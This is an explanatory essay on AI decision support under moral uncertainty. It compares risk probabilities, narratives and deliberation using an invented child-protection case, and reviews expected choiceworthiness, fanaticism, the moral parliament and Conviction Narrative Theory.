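# Narrative and deliberative reasoning alongside probability in AI decision support under moral uncertainty

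## What probability, stories and deliberation each contribute to a decision

Decision support means informing or recommending a choice for which a person or institution remains responsible. Hospitals, courts, banks and child protection agencies use statistical tools for this, and many of the newer tools rely on machine learning. These tools usually produce a probability or a score. Philosophers, lawyers, psychologists and computer scientists have proposed adding stories that make sense of a case, organised exchanges of reasons, or numerical weights for rival moral theories. The value of each addition depends on what a probability already contributes to a decision and what it leaves out.

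In an invented case, a child protection agency's tool estimates from a family's records that a six-year-old boy has a 20% probability of suffering serious harm in the coming year if he stays at home. His social worker can ask a court to remove him, or leave him with his mother and arrange support, such as a visiting nurse and help with the rent.

A caseworker deciding whether to remove a boy from his family does not know whether he will be harmed if he stays. This is empirical uncertainty, or ignorance of what is or will be the case, and better records or a better model can reduce it. She may also not know how much a child's safety should count against keeping a family together. This is moral uncertainty, and a perfect forecast would not remove it, because two colleagues can agree on everything that would follow from either option and still disagree about removing the boy. She faces radical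 uncertainty when nobody can list all the possible outcomes, and so nobody can assign them probabilities. For example, an aunt who appears in no record might offer the boy a home. The agency could assign a 5% probability to "anything else", but nobody could say how good or bad those outcomes would be. Conviction Narrative Theory is a psychological account of how people use stories to make choices under radical uncertainty.

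### What a probability does

A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. If the social worker's credence in serious harm is 0.20, her credence that the boy will escape it must be 1 − 0.20 = 0.80. Tversky and Kahneman (1983) point out in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* that people with different knowledge may assign different probabilities to the same event, and that outside random sampling, probability theory requires only this kind of consistency among a person's probabilities.

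The expected value of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose serious harm is valued at −100, an uneventful year at home at 0, and removal at −15 for the distress it causes, assuming that foster care has no dangers of its own. Leaving the boy at home then has an expected value of 0.20 × (−100) + 0.80 × 0 = −20, which is worse than the −15 for removal.

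Bayes' rule is used to update a credence on new evidence. The new credence in a hypothesis is the old one times the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the overall probability of the evidence. Suppose the social worker learns that the mother has attended every session of a parenting course, and that 30% of mothers do so in families where harm follows, compared with 60% in other families. Her credence in harm becomes (0.20 × 0.30) ÷ (0.20 × 0.30 + 0.80 × 0.60) ≈ 0.11. The expected value of leaving the boy at home rises to about −11, so support now has the higher expected value.

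A tool is calibrated if about 20 in 100 of the children it gives a 20% risk of harm come to harm, and likewise for its other values. Such forecasts are useful because an agency can check them against what happened, which is hard to do with "I'm worried about this one", and can compare thousands of families on one scale.

There is some evidence that scores help in practice. Since August 2016, staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have used a score from 1 to 20, produced by the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, to help decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) compares reports from before and after the tool's introduction. Beforehand, staff could look up the same county records but had little guidance on how to use them, and they were 11 percentage points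 more likely to investigate a report involving a Black child than one involving a White child. The tool narrowed that gap by 3.3 points, and the rates of false alarms and of missed cases fell for both groups. The findings call for caution because Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan belonged to the team that built the tool, according to Allegheny County's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* page, and because the study defines an error by whether a removal from home followed, which is close to what the score was designed to predict.

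The Allegheny model estimates the probability that, if staff investigate, a court will order the child's removal within two years. It does not estimate harm. Caseworkers and judges decide on removals, so the forecast already reflects their moral judgments. The county also uses the score more modestly than the agency in the invented case does. Staff consider it only when deciding whether to investigate, and the caseworkers who may later propose a removal never see it.

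Even if the 20% is a calibrated probability of harm, it does not determine the choice. If the probability stays at 20% but the value assigned to removal changes from −15 to −30, support becomes the better choice. If harm is as bad as *h* and removal as bad as *c*, removal is better when the probability of harm exceeds *c*/*h*, which is 15% with the original figures and 30% with the new ones. That ratio cannot be determined from data about families, because it expresses how much one kind of loss matters compared with another.

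Anyone who sets a threshold for action has picked such a ratio, knowingly or not. In Allegheny, investigation is the default when the score is above 17 and at least one child is 16 or younger, and staff need a supervisor's approval to decline it. *The Devil is in the Details*, the American Civil Liberties Union's examination of the values in the tool's design, discusses another threshold, which the designers used to select the model's variables and described in a footnote. One response to moral uncertainty, called maximising expected choiceworthiness, extends the arithmetic by giving credences to moral theories too.

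A single probability can look more precise than it is. If the 20% comes from 40 similar children, 8 of whom were harmed, a standard 95% interval runs from roughly 10% to 35%. That range includes the social worker's break-even point of 15%, so the data don't reliably show that the risk is above it, though she could think so from seeing only "20%" on a screen.

### What a story adds, and how it misleads

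A narrative is an account that links events, causes, and people's aims and values into a whole. Levine's *why stories are good for moral thinking* lists ways for a story to cohere without causal links: one person or a connected group does everything in it, its events build towards a significant conclusion, or they share a theme. A scenario is a specific narrative of what happened or could happen, compared with alternatives.

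The tool calculated the boy's 20% from three neglect reports, an eviction and his mother's arrest for drug possession. These may all come from one bad year in which she injured her back, took painkillers and lost her job, followed by new work and the parenting course by spring. Or each report may have followed the return of a violent partner, who has just written to say that he is coming back. The file would contain the same entries in either case, so the tool would give the same 20%.

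The partner's letter is evidence, and a modeller can account for it with Bayes' rule. Much of what stories contribute is evidence of this kind. But the history also changes the options and their values. Help with the rent addresses what went wrong in the bad year but does nothing about the partner. A court order might deal with him, and it was not one of the two original options. The −15 for removal was a guess for the typical child. It could be −40 for a boy who has been his little sister's main comfort since the eviction.

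A risk score need not distract people from the story of a case. Rittenhouse and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment in which Grimon and Mills randomized child protection workers' access to a risk score. Access reduced children's hospital admissions for injuries, and the pattern of results suggested that the score had freed workers to attend to other features of the allegations.

Coherence also makes stories misleading as evidence, because added detail makes a story more believable but less probable. The probability that two things both happen can never exceed the probability that one of them does, and judging otherwise is called the conjunction fallacy. In April 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked 245 students to estimate the chances of events in the following year. Half estimated the chance of a massive flood somewhere in North America that drowns more than 1,000 people, and their average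 was 2.2%. The other half estimated the chance of an earthquake in California causing a flood that drowns more than 1,000 people, and their average was 3.1%. The second estimate should have been lower, because any such flood in California is also a flood in North America.

The added detail makes a story seem more likely because it supplies a cause. When Tversky and Kahneman asked whether a randomly chosen man was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55, 58% of students picked the conjunction. When the age belonged to a different, unrelated man, 29% did. Reading "a heart attack" as "a heart attack and not over 55" may explain some answers, but a misreading of this kind does not explain the flood result, where each student saw only one version. Analysts at a forecasting congress in Istanbul made the same error, so professional practice in forecasting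 does not eliminate it.

Many people will think "she relapses, he moves back in and the boy gets hurt" is more likely than "the boy gets hurt", although it cannot be. Hopeful stories can mislead in the same way. A support plan in which the nurse visits, the rent gets paid and the mother keeps her job sounds convincing because each step is likely, but the plan can fail in many ways, each of them unlikely. Tversky and Kahneman still think scenarios are useful for stimulating the imagination, showing that an outcome is feasible and setting bounds on a probability, but misleading as the main way to estimate one.

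### Stories as moral reasons

The points above do not apply to the other use of stories, which is to work out what is right. Narrative ethics is a family of views, strongest in medical and feminist ethics, on which telling, hearing and interpreting the stories of particular lives is central to moral understanding. On the modest version, stories inform moral reasoning by sharpening perception and supplying facts about what matters to whom, but principles provide the justification. A more ambitious version treats narrative as itself a form of moral reasoning. Brody, a physician and philosopher, takes this second view and borrows Arthur Frank's phrase "thinking with stories", as opposed to thinking about them.

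*Principlism or narrative ethics* (McCarthy, 2003) discusses a case that shows the difference. Mrs C, who is 86 and has moderate dementia, lives in a nursing home. Her son Tony dies, and after the funeral she keeps asking how he is. The doctor in charge decides that staff must tell her the truth. They do so at least fifteen times, and each time she grieves as if for the first time. Then a nurse suggests that she put on the black dress she wore to the funeral. Mrs C still talks about Tony after that, but she no longer asks how he is.

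Someone who reasons from principles sees a conflict between respect for Mrs C's autonomy, which supports telling her the truth, and the duty to avoid causing harm. They would resolve it through reflective equilibrium, adjusting principles, rules and judgments about the particular case until they fit together. A narrativist asks instead what fits Mrs C's own life story. One commentator defended telling her the truth on roughly this ground, because her bond with her son remained part of who she was. Another called the doctor's devotion to truth-telling fanaticism and praised the nurse. The idea of the dress came from paying attention to Mrs C, and it would be hard to derive from a list of principles.

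It is less clear that fit with a story can *justify* a choice. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Ethics and Narrative Ethics* describes the most damaging objection, made by the bioethicist Tom Tomlinson. A life can continue coherently in more than one way, and to prefer one continuation a person must appeal to some ideal from outside the story. The boy's case supports this objection. "A mother recovers from a bad year" and "a pattern repeats itself" are both coherent, and their coherence doesn't settle whether to remove him. John Arras, another critic, reaches the milder conclusion that narrative supplements principles without replacing them, which seems about right for decisions about a third party like this child.

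It is also hard to keep stories out by reasoning only from "the facts of the case". Chambers argues in *The Fiction of Bioethics* that the cases ethicists use to test their ideas are themselves a kind of narrative. Somebody chose what to include in them, just as a social worker chose what to include in a file on the boy.

### Deliberation

McCarthy's version of narrative ethics offers an answer of sorts to Tomlinson. Its aim is less to unify everyone's moral beliefs than to open a dialogue in which people can challenge received views. Such a dialogue requires more than one person. Deliberation is a procedure in which people state reasons for and against the options, answer them and revise them before anyone chooses. It differs from aggregation, which combines separate judgments by a rule such as averaging or voting. If three colleagues put the boy's risk at 10%, 20% and 60%, the average is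 30%, but the group still needs to find out what the third colleague knows.

At a case conference, she can explain her reasons. She may have met the partner. The boy's teacher may report that he has stopped missing school, and the foster care coordinator may say that the only available placement would separate him from his sister. Some of these reasons concern the probability, others concern values, and a few may reveal a flaw in the score. In Allegheny, for example, the screener sees only the highest score among the children in the household, which may belong to a sibling.

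Exchanging reasons works best where an error is easy to recognise once somebody points it out. When Tversky and Kahneman confronted 24 physicians with their own conjunction errors in a group discussion, the physicians did not defend the errors, and most seemed dismayed. But people do not always accept a valid argument. Tversky and Kahneman also described to 58 students a fictional woman called Linda, who was outspoken and concerned with social justice. They gave the students a valid argument that Linda is more likely to be a bank teller than a feminist bank teller, and an invalid argument for the reverse, based on her resemblance to a feminist. The invalid argument was more convincing to 65% of the students. Moral disagreements seldom have an answer as clear as this one for people to converge on.

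The typical risk of deliberation is conformity. People defer to whoever is senior or speaks first, and their agreement looks like independent confirmation when it is not. If five people each judge correctly 70% of the time and judge independently, their majority is right about 84% of the time. If four of them follow the first speaker, the group is right only 70% of the time, as often as that speaker alone, but everyone leaves more confident. Having each member write down a judgment before the discussion preserves some independence.

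## Weighing moral theories by credence, or letting them bargain

A caseworker who knows the probability that a boy will come to harm at home can still be torn between two moral views. On one of them, only the harm to him counts. On the other, parents and children also have a right to live together, and the state wrongs them by separating them. Maximising expected choiceworthiness is a rule for acting on divided convictions of this kind, modelled on the way expected value handles doubt about facts. Choiceworthiness is how good a moral theory rates an option, expressed as a number. The rule averages an option's ratings, weighting each theory by the person's credence in it, and selects the option with the highest average:

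EC(*a*) = Σ C(*t*) × W(*t*, *a*)

EC(*a*) is the expected choiceworthiness of option *a*, C(*t*) is the person's credence in theory *t*, and W(*t*, *a*) is the choiceworthiness of *a* according to *t*. The sum includes every theory in which the person has any credence, and the credences add up to 1.

Suppose the caseworker has a credence of 0.6 in the harm-focused theory and 0.4 in the family-rights theory. The harm-focused theory's ratings are the expected values calculated earlier.

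| | Harm-focused theory (0.6) | Family-rights theory (0.4) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | −15 | −40 | 0.6 × (−15) + 0.4 × (−40) = −25 |
| Support at home | −20 | −10 | 0.6 × (−20) + 0.4 × (−10) = −16 |

Support scores higher overall, although the theory she finds more plausible favours removal. Under the harm-focused theory, removal scores only 5 points higher than support, while under the family-rights theory, support scores 30 points higher. Weighted by her credence in each theory, these differences become 3 points for removal and 12 for support. Removal would score higher overall only if her credence in the harm-focused theory exceeded about 86%.

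This sensitivity to what is at stake is the rule's main attraction. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) compares the rule with two simpler ones that lack this sensitivity, both of which would remove the boy. Under "My Favourite Theory", a person follows whichever theory she has the highest credence in, so the result depends on how she counts theories. If she has 10% credence in egoism and 90% in utilitarianism, but splits the 90% evenly among ten versions of utilitarianism, each version gets only 9% and she has to follow egoism. "My Favourite Option" avoids this problem because she chooses the option most likely to be permissible, but it treats a trivial wrong and a terrible one alike.

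### Comparing the scales of two theories

Under the family-rights theory, removal is much worse than support, but the theory doesn't fix a unit of measurement. Ratings of −4 and −1 would express the same view as −40 and −10. With the smaller numbers, removal scores 0.6 × (−15) + 0.4 × (−4) = −10.6 and support scores 0.6 × (−20) + 0.4 × (−1) = −12.4, so removal now scores higher, even though the caseworker hasn't changed her credences or her understanding of either theory. This happens whenever the family-rights scale shrinks to less than a quarter of its original size.

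Philosophers call this the problem of intertheoretic comparisons. It is especially hard to solve when one theory weighs gains and losses in welfare and another forbids an act absolutely. Newberry and Ord report that no method of comparison is widely accepted and that philosophers still dispute whether comparison is possible in principle.

One response is to rescale each theory's ratings so that every theory has an equal say. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues favour dividing each theory's ratings by their standard deviation, which equalises the variance across theories. This works badly in the boy's case because, with only two options, the gap between them always becomes 2 for both theories, so the theory with the higher credence always determines the choice, whatever the stakes. Removal now scores higher, −4.67 to −5.07.

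The result also depends on options that nobody would choose. Suppose the caseworker adds the option of leaving the family without any help, which the harm-focused theory rates −60 and the family-rights theory 0. After rescaling, the new option comes last with −1.79. But it widens the spread of the harm-focused theory's ratings, so rescaling shrinks that theory's gap between support and removal, and support now beats removal, −0.83 to −1.39. Kyle Bogosian, who in 2017 proposed building expected choiceworthiness into machines, would instead calculate the standard deviation over a large representative set of actions. A theory that rates removal among the worst things a state can do would then keep its large gap between removal and the other options, though somebody would still have to decide which actions are representative.

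### Fanaticism

Even if all theories shared a scale, a theory in which a person has almost no credence could control her decisions if its stakes were enormous. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a hypothetical firefighting robot that has time to deal with only one of two rooms. In the right-hand room, a collapsed person will die without help. Four people live in the left-hand room, and there is a 50% chance that they are at home, so going left saves two people on average. The robot has a credence of 0.99 in a utilitarian theory that rates left −1 and right −2. It has a credence of 0.01 in a theory of duty that rates left −10,000 and right −1,000, because abandoning someone in plain and immediate danger is almost unthinkable under that theory. The expected choiceworthiness is −100.99 for going left and −11.98 for going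 right, so the robot goes right, even though it has 99% credence in the theory that favors going left.

Szabo and colleagues give the first formal definition of the problem. A rule is *k*-fanatical if, for any initial set of theories and options, it is possible to add theories with a combined credence of at most *k* that override the others and determine the final ranking. A rule is not fanatical merely because it lets a theory break a tie between evenly matched rivals. They prove that maximising expected choiceworthiness is *k*-fanatical for every *k*, however small, because a large enough difference in choiceworthiness between options can always offset a theory's tiny credence.

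Szabo and colleagues propose two replacements. The first discards an option's highest and lowest ratings, up to a chosen share of the credence, and averages the rest. If that share is 10%, the robot ignores the theory of duty and goes left. The second ranks options by their median rating, weighted by credence, and is not fanatical at all. But the median has a serious drawback, which they acknowledge. If one theory has a credence above 0.5, it alone determines the ranking. The caseworker would have to remove the boy even if the family-rights theory rated removal at minus one million. It is not obvious that she should ignore a 40% chance, or even a 1% chance, of doing something monstrous.

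### A parliament of theories

The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested a different approach in 2006 and developed it with Ord. The person imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to her credence in it, and does what the parliament decides. The caseworker's parliament would have 60 delegates for the harm-focused theory and 40 for the family-rights theory.

In the version that Newberry and Ord prefer, the delegates first negotiate. They can trade votes on different motions, put forward a new option, or agree to support a compromise. Each delegate then casts one vote, believing that a lottery will decide and that an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. In fact, the option with the most votes wins. Belief in the lottery gives the majority a reason to bargain, because 40 opponents out of 100 delegates would mean a 40% chance of an outcome it dislikes.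 Since no lottery is actually held, the person never has to act on an option that almost no delegate supported.

Suppose the only options are removal and support. The lottery is then worth 0.6 × (−15) + 0.4 × (−20) = −17 to the harm-focused delegates, and 0.6 × (−40) + 0.4 × (−10) = −28 to the family-rights delegates. Now add a third option, in which the boy lives with an aunt nearby and sees his mother every day. If this option scores −16 on the harm-focused theory and −18 on the family-rights theory, both groups prefer it to the lottery, and all 100 delegates vote for it. Maximising expected choiceworthiness would still keep him at home, because support scores −16 and living with the aunt scores −16.8. Newberry and Ord argue more generally that averaging tends to favour options that are excellent on one theory and barely tolerable on another, while bargaining finds options that are acceptable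 on both.

The parliament also avoids the problems with scales and with fanaticism. Dividing all the family-rights ratings by ten makes no difference, because those delegates compare the aunt's home with the lottery using only their own ratings. Multiplying the ratings by a thousand doesn't win them more seats. It also doesn't matter whether 90 utilitarian delegates belong to one theory or to ten.

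But without the aunt, the delegates have nothing to trade within this one decision. Removal wins by 60 votes to 40, even though the family-rights theory has much more at stake. Its delegates could make that stake count only by giving up votes on other motions in exchange.

Newberry and Ord's example has a similar difficulty. Kira is choosing dinner, and would enjoy pork pie most, then linguine with clams, then lentil curry. Her parliament has 40 delegates who care only about human welfare, 30 who also care about pigs but not clams, 10 who care about all animals, and 20 who hold that eating pork is always forbidden. Newberry and Ord think the parliament would most plausibly choose the curry, because no delegate strongly objects to it. It is hard to see how bargaining over a single dinner would lead to that choice. The human-welfare delegates rank the curry last, and nobody can offer them anything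 in return for giving up a 40% chance of pork pie. They might accept the linguine if Kira likes it nearly as much. If they hold out and the other 60 delegates split evenly between linguine and curry, the pork pie wins with 40 votes. Delegates who believe the lottery will decide the outcome have no reason to unite behind one alternative, because doing so would not reduce the pie's chances.

The parliament shares other defects with real voting. Suppose three theories have a third of the delegates each. The first ranks three options in the order A, B, C, the second ranks them B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. In votes between pairs, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two to one. Someone who faces such choices one at a time can end up with a series of decisions that is worse, according to all her theories, than another series she could have chosen. Putting every decision of her life before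 the parliament at once would prevent this, but nobody could work out the result. Newberry and Ord recommend using common sense to decide how many decisions to bundle together.

They think this defect is almost unavoidable for any approach that avoids fanaticism. Nick Beckstead showed that any approach to uncertainty about facts must be reckless about tiny probabilities of enormous stakes, excessively timid, or inconsistent across choices in this way. They also concede that political theorists have never agreed on the best voting system. Fully specifying the parliament may be about as hard as designing an ideal government.

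### Systems that average moral views

Some researchers have built working models of the averaging rule. Martinho, Kroesen and Chorus (2021), in *Computer Says I Don’t Know*, estimated both the moral views and their weights from people's choices. In a 2017 experiment, 99 Dutch car commuters each said whether they supported or opposed 16 transport policies. Each policy raised or lowered car tax by €300 a year, commuting time by 20 minutes a day, serious injuries by 100 a year and deaths by 5 a year.

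Martinho and colleagues analysed the 1,584 choices with a latent class model, which assumes that the population contains a few groups whose members weigh consequences alike. The model estimates each group's size and weights together, with no labels given beforehand. One group, about 14% of the population, had lower tax as its only statistically significant concern. A second, about 65%, wanted improvements on all four counts and cared most about injuries. The third, about 22%, cared most about travel time. A standard statistical criterion favoured four or more groups, but the researchers chose three because they were easier to interpret. They then treated each group's share of the population as the credence in its view and averaged the groups' ratings of a policy.

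The resulting "morally uncertain" system behaved almost exactly like a "morally certain" one that used a single set of weights for everybody. Both ranked the 16 original policies identically. They disagreed on only 85 of 5,000 random pairs of policies (1.7%), and those were near-ties. Martinho and colleagues take these disagreements as a hint that moral uncertainty matters, and think the uncertain system's choices should generally be preferred.

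Each group rates a policy by adding up the same four consequences with its own weights, so averaging the three ratings just produces a fourth set of weights. The uncertain system therefore chooses between policies exactly as if it were certain of one compromise morality. The average no longer shows real conflicts, such as the one between drivers who want lower tax and drivers who want fewer injuries. It is also doubtful that a wish for lower car tax counts as a moral theory.

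Adrien Ecoffet and Joel Lehman's *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* brought moral uncertainty to systems that learn by trial and error from rewards. Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki (2023) applied the averaging rule to language models in *Towards Theory-based Moral AI*. They trained three copies of DeBERTa-v3, a small model by later standards, on examples meant to represent utilitarianism, the ethics of duty and virtue ethics. They weighted the three equally because roughly equal shares of philosophers in a survey endorsed consequentialism (32%), deontology (31%) and virtue ethics (37%). They compared the system with Delphi, a model trained on commonsense moral judgments, and asked three doctoral students in philosophy to assess the answers. They report that its output correlated to some extent with commonsense morality and was at least as appropriate as that of existing methods.

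Three judges are too few to establish much, and the ratings are unreliable. The researchers used the duty-based model's probability that an act was permissible as the act's choiceworthiness. If the model assigned a 99% probability to a white lie being wrong, and only 95% to a killing in unclear circumstances being wrong, it would therefore rate the lie as worse. The utilitarian examples were also flawed, because the crowdworkers who made them judged the well-being of the person in each sentence, while utilitarianism counts everyone the act affects. Takeshita and colleagues acknowledge this, and chose the examples because no others based on ethical theories existed.

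They also rescaled each theory's ratings by their standard deviation across the options being compared. With two options and three equally weighted theories, this rescaling turns expected choiceworthiness into a majority vote, for the same reason that it ignored the stakes in the boy's case.

### Credences that depend on the situation

All these systems give a theory the same weight in every decision. Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, argue that the weight should vary with the circumstances, and even between options in the same decision. In their example, a robot in a burning hospital, in a country under blockade, can save either a store of scarce insulin or an unconscious patient. Utilitarianism favours the insulin if the blockade continues, but the robot has too little time and computing power to predict reliably whether it will. The robot can follow a rule to rescue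 people in immediate danger without that forecast.

Szabo and Modgil multiply each theory's credence by a number between 0 and 1 for how well the theory works in the situation, then rescale the results to add up to 1. Suppose utilitarianism starts with a credence of 0.6 and the rule with 0.4. For the left-hand room, utilitarianism gets a factor of 0.1 because the forecast is unreliable, and the rule gets a factor of 1. Utilitarianism's credence there falls to 0.06 ÷ (0.06 + 0.40) ≈ 0.13, and the rule's rises to 0.87. The credences for the right-hand room stay the same. A more cautious version takes the lower of the credence and the factor instead of multiplying them, which gives 0.2 and 0.8 after rescaling.

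The adjustment doesn't change the choice in this example. The two rooms are rated 1 and 0 under utilitarianism, and 0 and 3 under the rule. The patient wins by 1.2 to 0.2 with the cautious version, and would also have won with the original credences, by 1.2 to 0.6, because of the scale of the ratings.

In a second example, the robot chooses an option that both theories rate lower. One theory rates left 1 and right 0. The other rates left 4 and right 3, using a forecast for the left-hand room and a firm rule for the right. The forecast is poor, so the second theory keeps its full weight only for the right-hand room. Left then scores 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.2, and right scores about 0.87 × 3 ≈ 2.61, so the robot goes right. This breaks the weak Pareto principle, which requires an overall ranking to respect a unanimous preference. Szabo and Modgil prove that expected choiceworthiness can violate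 the principle when combined with either of their adjustments. A violation is possible only if some theory rates the worse option higher than another theory rates the better one, as happens here, where the second theory gives right a 3 and the first gives left a 1.

They defend the result as a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group reverses when the groups are combined. In their account of admissions at Berkeley, each department admitted a higher proportion of women than of men, but the university as a whole admitted a lower proportion, because women applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. This comparison arguably counts against them, because the department figures are the better guide to whether Berkeley treated women fairly. By analogy, the robot should rely on the verdict that all the theories support rather than on the combined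 score.

The adjustment also confuses two kinds of uncertainty. A slow processor makes the robot's forecast less reliable without making utilitarianism less likely to be true. A utilitarian would handle a doubtful forecast by giving the insulin a lower expected value, which changes the theory's rating but not its credence. In the boy's case, if the agency halved the harm-focused theory's weight for support because the risk score was unreliable, support's result would improve from −16 to about −14.3. Leaving him at home would look better merely because the agency knew less about the danger.

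Szabo and Modgil are more convincing when they discuss unfamiliar situations. A rule against vehicles in a park was never meant to stop an ambulance, so it makes sense to trust the rule less in that case. They did not test their ideas on people or machines, and they do not claim that anyone does or should adjust credences by their formulas.

### Whether a parliament deliberates

Newberry and Ord point out that the simpler rules are also parliaments, but with different procedures. My Favourite Theory gives the largest party absolute power. Maximising expected choiceworthiness is range voting, in which delegates score every option and the highest total wins, with no negotiation or strategic voting. Their proposal adds bargaining between delegates.

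Bargaining still falls short of deliberation because the delegates' aims are fixed. A delegate for family rights never concedes that the other side has a point about the boy's safety, and the session doesn't change the caseworker's credences. Once she knows the options and ratings, she could in principle calculate which deals are possible without imagining any conversation. A simulated parliament is therefore best understood as a sophisticated form of aggregation.

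Bargaining could help more when delegates propose new options, since looking for a compromise might prompt the caseworker to ask whether the boy has relatives nearby. But imagined delegates know only what she knows, while a colleague at a real meeting may have met the boy's aunt.

### Where the credences come from

Every method described above needs credences, but none produces them. Martinho and colleagues used shares of the population, while Takeshita and colleagues used a survey of philosophers. Both figures measure how popular a view is. If 40% of people believe in a strong right to family life, a public agency has reason to take the view seriously because it acts on everyone's behalf, but this does not show that the view has a 40% chance of being right. If half of a society were certain of a view and the other half were certain it was wrong, the resulting credence would be 0.5 even though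 nobody was uncertain.

Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, argue that collecting people's views shifts the moral choices to whose views count, how to elicit them and how to combine them. In one example, a content moderation system must decide whether to censor the "Napalm Girl" photograph from the Vietnam War. Censoring it protects a child's dignity but suppresses a historical document, while leaving it up does the reverse and also keeps public-domain material available. With the same facts and values, the result depends on the rule for combining them. If the system counts the points in favour, leaving the photograph up wins by two to one. If it looks only at the most decisive consideration for each option, the two are tied. If any serious objection is enough to rule an option out, neither is acceptable.

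A person could instead rely on her own confidence in a moral theory, but she cannot check it against outcomes the way an agency can check its risk scores. We have no record of how often theories held with a credence of 0.6 turned out to be correct.

Szabo and Modgil suggest that conversation could help. In their example, Sally asks an AI assistant to plan a holiday and prefers Malaga to Lanzarote because of its smaller carbon footprint. The assistant reminds her that she used to choose places with better-value hotels, which favours Lanzarote. She replies that sustainability matters more this time because the weather will be good and she will hardly be in the hotel. The assistant learns from her answer for future trips. Sally and the assistant would be deliberating about the weights themselves, though this is only a proposal so far. Sally's answer is more useful than a bare 0.6 because it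 includes a reason, which would no longer apply if the forecast changed to a week of rain.

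## Conviction Narrative Theory and the proposal for wise machines

The averaging rule and the parliament of theories both require a person to already have numbers. Johnson, Bilovich and Tuckett (2023), in *Conviction Narrative Theory*, argue that people lack such numbers for many everyday decisions and use stories to make them. Their theory covers choices under radical uncertainty, where nobody can list the possible outcomes.

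To make a decision, a person needs a way to represent what will happen and a way to combine that with what she wants. In standard decision theory, probabilities represent the future, and expected value combines them with her preferences. Johnson and colleagues ask where the numbers for this calculation come from. In their theory, people use narratives in place of probabilities and emotions in place of expected value.

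Values can be as hard to measure as probabilities. Someone choosing between careers as a clarinettist and a lawyer may find neither one better. If the two were exactly equal, a 1% pay rise for the clarinettist would decide the choice, but usually it doesn't. So the careers aren't equal either, and it is hard to see how both could be measured on one scale. This is a difficulty for expected choiceworthiness, which needs a scale within each moral theory and a way to compare scales between theories.

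### From a noise in the night to a decision

In this theory, a narrative is a representation in one person's mind, which that person may never tell as a story. It can represent what causes what, the order of events, what the situation resembles, and what is good or bad about it. For example, many people understand a central bank by analogy with a car, where printing money is like pressing the accelerator. Many also assume that bad things such as inflation and unemployment cause one another, although the opposite is often true.

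A representation counts as a narrative if it contains at least one of these four kinds of information and could incorporate the others. This definition is broad enough that "My boss is grumpy on Mondays" seems to qualify, and few practical decisions rest on less information than that.

Johnson and colleagues illustrate the theory with a widow who wakes to a strange sound. They divide her decision into four processes:

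- **Explanation.** She compares a burglar narrative and a noisy-cat narrative with the time of night and the type and length of the noise. She relies on rough rules, such as favouring a simple explanation or one that covers more of the evidence. She doesn't experience this as reasoning by rules. One story just feels right.
- **Simulation.** She adopts the burglar narrative and runs it forward once for each option. If she goes to look, he attacks her. If she stays in bed, she loses her possessions. If she takes a baseball bat, she scares him off.
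- **Affective evaluation.** She reacts emotionally to each imagined future, and the reaction draws her towards an option or away from it. She may respond to general features, such as how pleasant or controllable the situation would be, or to whichever goal matters most at the time. Emotion also keeps her going once she is on the stairs and having second thoughts. This is the "conviction" in the theory's name.
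- **Communication.** People pass on fragments of narratives, such as a cause, a memorable comparison or an emotional tone. The widow's idea of what burglars do presumably came from neighbours and the news. Fragments that a whole group holds in common make up a shared narrative, which changes as people retell it and act on it.

Johnson and colleagues distinguish two ways a person can hold a conviction. In an integrated state, she acts on her story while staying alert to evidence against it, whereas in a divided state she shuts that evidence out.

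The widow's choice may not be the best example, because Johnson, Bilovich and Tuckett concede in *Narratives, Probabilities, and the Currency of Thought*, their reply to critics, that standard analysis might handle it. They are more confident in the examples of career choices, pandemic preparedness and climate policy.

### Evidence that people choose this way

Much of the theory builds on the Story Model of the psychologists Pennington and Hastie, who gave people realistic trial evidence and asked for a verdict. People overwhelmingly defended their verdicts with causal stories rather than lists of facts. When Pennington and Hastie scrambled the order of the evidence, which made it harder to build a coherent story, the verdicts changed sharply. Since the evidence itself was the same, the stories probably helped determine the verdicts.

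Tuckett's interviews with 52 experienced money managers, in 2007 and 2011, are weaker evidence for the theory. About 90% told at least one story about why an investment was exceptional, and 88% told at least one in which they raised a worry and then answered it. But managers who have to justify their trades will have stories ready regardless of how they made their decisions. Johnson and colleagues accept that interviews cannot establish how people think.

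Their own experiments test for errors that narrative thinking would produce. In one, participants forecast the share prices of fictitious companies. Some of them read news that had come out before the latest price, so according to standard financial theory the price already reflected it. Without news, participants expected a rise of 4.3% over two weeks. With good news they expected a rise of 10.1%, and with bad news a fall of 5.9%. Real prices drift a little after news and then return towards their earlier trend, so an informed forecaster would expect the gap to narrow with time. In the one-year forecasts the gap was wider, with a rise of 16.1% expected after good news and a fall of 5.9% after bad news. Participants seemed to have sorted the companies into good and bad. In another experiment, people expected a price trend to continue even after reading that the latest change was random.

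Johnson and colleagues found evidence of what they call digitization, which is treating a probable story as certain and an improbable one as false. Participants learned that one government policy had a 75% chance and another a 25% chance, and then forecast market prices. Their forecasts changed a lot when the likelier policy's effect changed, but not when the other policy's effect did. Suppose the likelier policy would lower prices by 10% and the other would raise them by 6%. Weighting both effects by their probabilities gives a forecast of 0.75 × (−10) + 0.25 × 6 = −6%. Someone who digitizes forecasts −10%, and would still do so if the less likely policy doubled prices.

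If a caseworker digitized a 20% risk of serious harm to a boy at home, she would treat it as zero. But she might not digitize it, because people keep a less likely possibility in mind when it involves danger or a moral violation, and expertise may also help.

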